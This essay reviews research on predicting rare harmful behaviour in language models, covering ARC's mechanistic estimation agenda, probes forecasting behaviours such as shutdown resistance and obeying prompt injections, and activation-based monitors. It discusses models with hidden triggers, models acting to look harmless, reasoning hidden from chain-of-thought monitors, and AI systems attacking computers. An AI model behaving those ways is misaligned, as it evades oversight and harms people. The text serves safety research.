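Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input and outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate an average output of 1. If the structural explanation predicts an average of 0, a mechanistic estimator would count only the inputs it had checked and return 100/2¹⁰⁰. It could return 1 only if the explanation gave a reason to expect an output of 1 on the other inputs too. This rule guards against a network that behaves well only on inputs that resemble tests, though it seems perverse for an ordinary network.

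In this first version, the explanation could state the answer. ARC prevented this by giving the network a second input c and requiring the estimator to be accurate on average over random values of c. A short explanation can't list the answer for every c, so it has to describe something more general about the network.

An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it. In ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains and takes about as long as the training.

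The principle is only that an estimator can match sampling, because some behaviour has no structure that would let it do better. If a network's average output depends on 1,024 effectively random calculations, an estimator can do little more than check them one at a time. ARC expects trained networks to have much more structure, so an estimator that always matches sampling would usually do far better than sampling on them, but this is still a hope, and the principle itself is unproven.

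### Explanations that no person could read

Most interpretability research aims for explanations that people can understand, at least in part. ARC expects a full explanation of a network to be written in a formal language, as large as the network, and possibly just as incomprehensible.

Such an explanation could still be useful to an algorithm. For example, it might be a list of ten million corrections, each recording that two internal features are active together slightly more or less often than they would be if they were independent. A person would learn little from any one entry and couldn't combine them all mentally, but a program could apply every correction and calculate how they change the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

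A developer would then know the probability, and perhaps how to adjust the weights to lower it, without understanding why the model was dangerous. A Shapley attribution of risk, by contrast, identifies causes that a person can inspect. An unreadable explanation also makes errors harder to notice. ARC relies on a guarantee that the estimates would be accurate on average over the randomness of training, and does not require the estimator to be able to verify the explanation.

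### Carrying cumulants through the layers

The strongest support for the principle so far comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons with random weights and normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any input.

Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the activations in each layer with statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates the cumulants after each layer in turn, up to some maximum order K. It calculates the effect of each weight matrix on the cumulants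 exactly, and it approximates the activation functions with polynomials.

For example, if a rectified linear unit receives a standard normal input, its output has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and a variance of 0.34. If a unit in the next layer receives the difference between two such independent outputs, its input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.68. Treating that input as normal gives the next-layer unit an average output of 0.33, but the exact average is 0.28. The error arises because the difference isn't normal. It is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both original inputs are negative.

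Higher-order cumulants correct for departures from a normal distribution. Width also helps, because a unit that sums hundreds of outputs receives an input much closer to normal. Wu and colleagues found that in sufficiently wide networks, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width.

They also prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires the target error to be small enough. In experiments with rectified linear units and a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to order four did worse than sampling.

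These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The current programs often run slower than sampling, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware.

The advantage was especially large for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that output 1 for values above 3 and 0 otherwise. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000. With the same computation, sampling would estimate such a probability as zero about 99% of the time. The algorithm beat every baseline until the probabilities were nearly 100 times lower.

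### From random weights to trained ones

These tests of cumulant propagation used only untrained networks with random weights, which had learned no behavior that could be safe or dangerous. The method relies on this randomness to keep the activations close to normally distributed. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm has no way to identify which ones to track.

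ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the explanation after each step of training and identify the new high-order terms that matter. There has been partial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second layer is trained. But *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of finding structure and using it, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". In 2026, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimators, but again for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal.

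Working through a network one layer at a time also has a flaw that ARC itself considers fundamental. Let h be a complicated function that equals 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. The first layer of a network passes on both x and h(x). The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values agree. They always agree, so the correct average output is 1. An estimator that summarises each layer separately treats the two values as independent and gives an average of 0.5. ARC concludes that an estimator must describe all the layers together.

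A more general mathematical objection is that a model could act catastrophically whenever its input solves a certain logic puzzle, and counting the solutions to such a puzzle is intractable in general. ARC replies that an estimator doesn't have to solve every possible puzzle, because it needs only as much information as the process that created the model had. If training selected a puzzle with many solutions, an algorithm with access to the training process could take this into account.

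ARC also wants to build the explanation during training because it might be impossible to tell from a model's finished weights what the model does. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code tells you nothing you couldn't learn by running it. An estimator given only the finished weights of a model scrambled this way would have no advantage over testing.

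### Which catastrophes, and on which inputs

Even a perfect estimator needs a precise definition of catastrophe, and nobody can yet write one for the real world. ARC suggests using a weaker, trusted AI system to detect catastrophes, giving it extra time to examine each output and letting it question the stronger system. If the detector catches only some catastrophes, the estimate is too low but may still separate a dangerous model from a harmless one. If the stronger system can identify catastrophic actions that the detector never catches, the estimate would be falsely reassuring. False alarms could also make up most of the estimate, as they can when a judge labels sampled responses.

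ARC has put little work into this because it thinks estimation is more likely to fail. Its proposed solution is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would distinguish an action that looks harmless because it is harmless from one that a model chose in order to look harmless. *A Mike's-Eye View* says it cannot explain how this would work and mostly sets it aside for now.

The choice of input distribution causes a similar problem. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, describes it in *Low Probability Estimation*, one of three critical posts that ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends. A model might behave harmlessly until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a mathematical challenge. The chance that a random string of 309 digits is one of the two factors is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁹. An estimate based on random inputs could be exactly right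 and still useless, because somebody may one day factor the number and publish the result.

ARC accepts that widening the distribution of inputs won't catch every such trigger. It proposes that the estimate should include whatever the model has learned about the inputs it will encounter, but extracting that knowledge is another unsolved problem. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* who has returned to work at ARC says that ARC's answers to many of the objections are clearer and more falsifiable in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting.

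The benefit for safety is also unproven. ARC mainly argues that ordinary training does nothing about a danger that never appears in the training samples, whereas training on a mechanistic estimate could make the model avoid it. Wu and colleagues showed that such training is possible when they used their estimates to teach a tiny network to imitate a random one. It was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, and the task included no rare danger. If the method improves, it could also make ordinary training more efficient and speed up development of more capable models. A stronger test would hide a rare trigger in a trained model, withhold every prompt that activates it, and check whether the estimated probability of harm rises.

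## Direct tests of whether distributional information anticipates harmful behaviour

Some recent studies test more directly whether researchers can use a model's activations to predict its behaviour before it happens. The researchers could check their predictions by sampling because the behaviours are far more common than the catastrophes that ARC worries about.

### Probes trained on resampled probabilities

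In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov and colleagues studied six behaviours in four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Three came from multiple-choice questions: taking a small reward now over a larger one later, resisting shutdown, and putting money first. The other three were complying with a harmful request, obeying an instruction hidden in the input (a prompt injection), and siding with a person whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged in the wrong.

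The study first sampled ten responses to each prompt. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some responses but not in others. The remaining prompts might also do so with more samples, because a behaviour that occurs in 5% of responses has about a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample of ten.

They then resampled the rest of the response from the end of each sentence, usually ten times, and trained a linear probe to predict the resulting probability of the behaviour from the activations at that point. They used 100 prompts for training and another 100 for testing. The probe was right 64% to 91% of the time about whether the behaviour was more likely than not, and more than 70% of the time in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. Its average error in probability was about 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice questions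 and mostly 0.1 to 0.2 for the other behaviours.

Part of that error comes from the labels. If the true probability is 50%, the fraction observed in ten continuations differs from it by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect probe would appear to be off by that much. The accuracy figures can also overstate a probe's skill when one outcome dominates. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, complied with only about 16% of harmful requests, so a predictor that always predicted refusal would be right most of the time.

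Small differences in wording had large effects, even when a reader would have no reason to expect them. In one example, DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model complied with a request 70% of the time if its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to", but 40% of the time if it began "Alright, so I need to".

Kortukov and colleagues also trained a probe only on activations from finished answers, which is how researchers usually find directions for steering. It was worse than the original probe at predicting all six behaviours from the reasoning, especially early on, but did about as well on the answers. They conclude that models represent an upcoming behaviour differently from one already in the text. However, the answer-only probe had fewer sentences to learn from and was not trained on activations from the middle of a chain of thought, and either difference could account for some of the gap. The experiment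 is therefore weaker evidence for two separate representations than for the practical warning that a probe trained only on answers may predict poorly from reasoning.

The predictions were accurate enough to steer the models' behaviour. At each step the model wrote ten candidate sentences, and the program kept the one for which a probe predicted the lowest probability of the behaviour. This reduced how often DeepSeek's model sided with people who were in the wrong, from 70% to 14%. Keeping the sentence with the highest predicted probability instead raised the rate to 94%. The rates of all six behaviours moved in the intended direction in all four models, although the rarest, wealth seeking in gpt-oss-20b, fell only from 7.7% to 6.3%.

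The study doesn't show whether the resampled probabilities were worth the extra computation. A probe trained on single outcomes, labelled 1 or 0, also learns to predict a probability, because the average of those labels is the probability. With the same computation, the researchers could have taken one continuation from each of ten times as many sentences, and perhaps covered many more prompts.

### Forecasting the average answer or the whole distribution

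In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) compared forecasts of a model's average answer with forecasts of the whole distribution of its answers. They sampled four answers to each prompt from Qwen3.5-9B and averaged one layer's activations over each answer's tokens, which gave one vector of 4,096 numbers per answer. They then trained other networks to forecast these vectors from the activations Qwen produces while reading the prompt.

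Two of the four methods, a linear map and an MLP, forecast only the average vector. A third put a normal distribution around the MLP's forecast. The fourth, a flow model, learned to turn random noise into plausible answer vectors, so it can represent distributions of almost any shape. For the main results, all four trained on 500,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

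The table shows how well the methods forecast the mean and the spread. R² is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always guessing the overall average. The rank correlation measures how well a method predicts which prompts get more varied answers.

| Prompts | R² of the MLP's mean forecast | Rank correlation of spread, normal | Rank correlation of spread, flow | Predicted ÷ observed variance, normal | Predicted ÷ observed variance, flow |
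|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| WeirdChat (unexpected behaviours) | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| LMSYS, answered by Gemma 4 12B | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Before a model writes its first answer, its activations can therefore reveal a good deal about how much its answers will vary. The forecasts were too wide in every case, though. The Gemma results, which used only 100,000 training prompts, also show that an accurate forecast of the mean doesn't guarantee a useful forecast of the spread. The correlation for the normal distribution was near zero because, for Gemma, the selection procedure always chose a version that gives every prompt the same spread.

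To test whether the forecasts help predict bad behaviour, He and Jiralerspong had GPT-6 Luna label 10,640 answers to WeirdChat prompts. They trained a probe to recognise the behaviours in the activations of real answers, then applied it to the forecasts. For the distribution forecasts, they drew 1,024 vectors per prompt and averaged the probe's probabilities. Their baseline was a classifier that predicted the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations.

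The main score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if the bad answers rank near the top. The MLP's mean forecast beat the direct baseline in all four groups of behaviours, though some of the gains were small. The groups were any target behaviour, safety failures, self-harm or eating disorders, and deception or false claims of capability. Forecasting a distribution did not consistently improve the score further. The normal distribution did about as well as the MLP on self-harm and deception, and the flow's relative performance varied by group.

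A second score measures the chance that a randomly chosen bad answer ranks above a randomly chosen good one. On this score, the best method differed by group: the normal distribution for any target behaviour, the flow for safety failures, the MLP for self-harm, and the linear map for deception. One would expect this result if the methods were about equally good and luck determined the order.

The forecasters' advantage over the direct baseline may come from predicting the answer first, or from training on about two million extra answers to LMSYS prompts. The direct classifier couldn't learn from those answers because they had no behaviour labels.

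Another of their experiments suggests that much of the forecast depends more on the prompt than on anything specific to the model answering it. The MLP forecast Qwen3.5's answers with an R² of 0.81 when it used activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.86 when it used Qwen3.5's own. A model that needs little compute could perhaps screen prompts for one that needs more, but it would be less useful for finding a flaw that only the second model has.

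### When the spread changes the ranking

A little algebra shows why modelling the distribution may add so little. Let z be the probe's score for an answer, so that the probe gives a probability of σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) that the answer is bad. Suppose z is normally distributed across the answers to one prompt, with mean m and standard deviation s. The average probability is then approximately

σ( m / √(1 + πs²/8) )

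If s is the same for every prompt, this formula ranks the prompts in the same order as m. Both scores above depend only on the ranking, so knowing the spread would not improve them.

The spread matters if it differs between prompts. Suppose one prompt has m = −3 and s = 1, and another has m = −4 and s = 4. The first looks more dangerous if we use only the mean (4.7% compared with 1.8%). But the second is more dangerous when we average over the answers (about 18% compared with 7%), because its answers vary enough that some have high scores. Here s plays the same role as feature b in the two-feature example.

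The methods tested may have been unable to detect such differences. The normal distribution has the same shape for every prompt and can only widen or narrow as a whole, so it can't represent a prompt whose answers agree in most respects but differ in whether they are harmful. The flow can in principle, but it learned from only four answers per prompt. Averaging over the whole answer also hides brief harm, since a harmful sentence of 20 tokens makes up only 2% of the average for a 1,000-token answer. The results are therefore evidence against these particular distribution forecasts, at these levels of rarity, more than against the idea that distributional information can anticipate harmful behaviour.

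He and Jiralerspong found that adding more prompts to the training set helped more than adding more answers per prompt. At 100,000 prompts, going from 8 to 16 answers raised the MLP's R² by only 0.003. This is evidence against heavy resampling, but R² measures the quality of the average forecast, so we can infer little from it about rare answers.

### A warning after the first token

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations just after a response's first token to predict whether the response will be harmful. It picks out the activation dimensions that best separate harmful from harmless responses, groups those that behave alike, and feeds the group averages from several layers to a small classifier. The paper tests this method on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts from five safety datasets.

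The main score is F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are harmful with the share of harmful responses that the method flags. ForeSight had the highest F1 in nine of ten comparisons, and its F1 for Llama ranged from 64% to 79%. Classifiers that read the prompt and the first ten tokens of text mostly did worse, so the activations after one token seem to contain information that isn't yet apparent from the opening words.

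The scores for Qwen depend on very few harmful responses. On the HarmEval dataset, the reported figures fit only if the test set contained one harmful response among 94. ForeSight flagged it, along with one harmless response, for an F1 of 83%. If it had flagged nothing, its accuracy would have been the same, but its F1 would have been about 50%.

The comparison also appears to mix two definitions of F1. ForeSight's figures match F1 averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, while the figures for Latent Guard, a rival method that also uses activations, match F1 for the harmful class alone. When both methods are scored by the average, which can be worked out from the reported accuracies, ForeSight still beats Latent Guard in eight of ten comparisons, but its lead for Llama on the S-Eval dataset shrinks from 9.7 points to 3.4.

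ForeSight's performance dropped on unfamiliar data. When Wang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on the other four, the average F1 was 42% to 59% for Llama and 59% to 72% for Qwen. They had also discarded every response on which their three judges disagreed, so the test left out the borderline cases. Because they sampled only one response to each prompt, a prompt that produces harm half the time is labelled either harmful or harmless. ForeSight therefore makes a prediction about one response, without explicit information about the distribution, and a distributional method should have to beat simple competitors like it.

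### Prediction without explanation

A probe can predict harm without showing what causes it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied the difference between predicting and explaining behaviour by training 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted every training string equally well. A model could check whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal, or whether the parentheses were properly nested. The rules give different answers for strings such as "))((", which never appeared in training.

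The models' attention patterns on familiar strings gave a clue to which rule they had learned, whereas their accuracy did not, because all of them did almost perfectly. Some heads attended differently to positions where there had been more closing than opening parentheses, which is the information needed to check nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head on familiar strings mostly followed the nesting rule on new ones. Of the models that mostly followed the rule, 68% had such a head.

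Li and colleagues then disabled the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This weakened the nesting rule in models with one type of these heads, as expected, but strengthened it in models with the other type. The presence of those heads therefore predicted a behaviour that their attention patterns weakened. In a second experiment, on turning English statements into questions, removing the predictive heads made almost no difference.

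Red hair is a similar sign. It is associated with a different response to painkillers, so an anaesthetist might reasonably note it, but dyeing the patient's hair wouldn't change that response. A developer can use a sign like this to decide which model or prompt to watch, but needs to know the cause to repair the model.

The distinction also matters for prediction, because a sign may stop working when conditions change. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to male doctors in data where every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. The neuron could be detecting either doctors or men, and no test on that data can distinguish the two. In the parentheses experiment, a quarter of the heads of one type switched to the opposite pattern on the new strings. The effect of disabling attention on familiar strings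 also correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on new ones.

Of the 30 single-layer models trained without a penalty on large weights, 18 judged the new strings by their first symbol alone. They never used this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have lowered their accuracy. A tester would therefore not have seen this failure in samples from the familiar distribution, however many they drew.

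### Confident harm

The most serious objection to using uncertainty as a safety signal is that a model can be confidently harmful. If it gives bomb-making instructions every time someone asks, its answers have no more uncertainty than those of a model that always refuses. Entropy treats the two alike, as a comparison of three prompts shows:

| Probability of a harmful answer | Likeliest answer | Entropy of harmful or harmless | Harmful answers in 1,000 |
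|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Harmless | 0.011 bits | 1 |
| 0.5 | Either | 1 bit | 500 |
| 0.999 | Harmful | 0.011 bits | 999 |

An alarm triggered by high entropy would catch only the middle prompt. One triggered by low entropy would be no better, because nearly all safe prompts have low entropy too. In the study by Kortukov and colleagues, the prompts without mixed outcomes included some where a model always showed the behaviour and others where it never did.

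Semantic entropy misses consistently wrong answers for the same reason. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) notes that individual token probabilities might still reveal uncertainty in such cases. But on the paper's synthetic arithmetic problems, token confidence did worse than chance at predicting errors.

This objection rules out using uncertainty to measure danger, but it doesn't rule out using the distribution. The probability of harm is also a property of the distribution, and it distinguishes all three prompts in the table. In theory, a team can attribute that probability to its causes as easily as it can attribute the entropy, but it would also have to define harm, which an entropy calculation doesn't require.

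For the confidently harmful prompt, however, a point prediction is just as good and takes much less compute. One greedy answer reveals the danger, and explaining that answer would explain the harm. Information about the distribution is most useful on the first prompt, where the most likely answer is harmless and a tester who reads a few samples will probably see nothing wrong. Explaining that answer would show why the model usually refuses, but the reasons it sometimes doesn't might be quite different.

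Both approaches can miss a model that misbehaves only on a trigger phrase, like the brittle chatbot described earlier. Resampling its answers to other prompts won't reveal the misbehaviour. Finding the trigger requires either the right prompt or a method that can detect it in the weights.

### Monitors in deployed systems

Companies already use activations to monitor models for bad behaviour. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-standing goal of fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of that work is monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words.

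The usual alternative is to read what the model writes, including its chain of thought. Lindsey worries that this will become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads activations could in principle detect what the text leaves out.

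Anthropic is starting to base its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, such as those in its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team also uses interpretability to work out what a model was "thinking" when it did something it shouldn't have, as in recent incidents where AI systems attacked real computers.

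A monitor's flag can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand how well they work.

A monitor of this kind evaluates the response that the model is producing now, so it works without an estimate of how often the model would do the same in other samples. The distribution matters more for setting up the monitor. Suppose one response in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful responses while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. Reviewers would read about 110 flagged responses for each harmful one they found. If most of the risk came from 1% of prompts, and the developer could recognise those prompts in advance, applying the monitor only to them would remove about 99% of the false alarms. Estimates of per-prompt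 risk would be useful for this even if no one could explain them.

### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether explaining the distribution works better than explaining point predictions, researchers would have to give both approaches the same data and computation. Sampling often uses the most computation. Pishehvar and colleagues studied a system that samples ten answers from a small model and passes the question to a large model if they disagree. Even if the large model handles only 10% of the questions, the system is cheaper than using the large model for everything only if one answer from the large model costs more than about 11 times as much as one from the small model. Similarly, researchers should compare a method that needs ten continuations per sentence with a simple probe trained on ten times as many examples, and with testers who spend the whole budget on reading more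 responses.

The comparison also needs a baseline that uses no information from the model. Pishehvar and colleagues found that a rule based on the length of the numbers and the count of operations predicted errors on their arithmetic problems as well as semantic entropy, which they had first thought was a strong predictor. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, semantic entropy beat their measure of difficulty by a wide margin. The equivalent baseline for harm would be a classifier that uses only the text of the prompt. If it predicts harm as well as the activations do, the test has shown only that some requests are dangerous, which was already known.

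The harmful test cases should be of kinds not used to develop the method. Holding out individual prompts is not enough if the training set contains very similar ones. He and Jiralerspong drew their training and test prompts for the behaviour experiment from the same catalogue, so a method could do well by recognising familiar kinds of request. A stricter test would hold out a whole category, such as deception, until the final evaluation.

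The cases should also be rare and have independently measured risks. Importance sampling could estimate risks as low as one in a million for individual prompts, subject to its usual errors. Single labels can't provide these measurements, because a response labelled harmless may come from a prompt with a risk of zero or 30%. Accuracy at predicting such labels also mostly reflects the common cases.

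The scoring rule has to reward accuracy in the tail. The Brier score barely penalises a forecaster who puts a risk at one in a million when it is really one in a thousand. The logarithmic score, which is minus the log of the probability given to what actually happened, penalises that error about a tenth as much as stating 80% confidence when the true figure is 65%. A safety team would be better served by measuring the share of total expected harm that comes from the prompts a method ranks as most dangerous. If reviewers have time to examine one prompt in a thousand, a method that selects prompts accounting for half of the expected harm is useful even if its probabilities are off by a factor of ten.

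A probe may predict well without helping a person understand anything, so explanations need a further test. Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation should make falsifiable predictions, and that anticipating failures is one way to test it. A study could give one group of safety testers attributions of the model's most likely answer and another group attributions of its probability of harm. A third group would receive no explanations but could use the saved computation to draw extra samples. All three groups would then review prompts they had never seen and pick the ones they expected to be dangerous.

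Such a study would have to be large. If the new prompts included 20 dangerous ones, and one group found 12 of them and the other found 8, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 200 dangerous prompts, a difference of 120 to 80 would be very unlikely to be due to chance.
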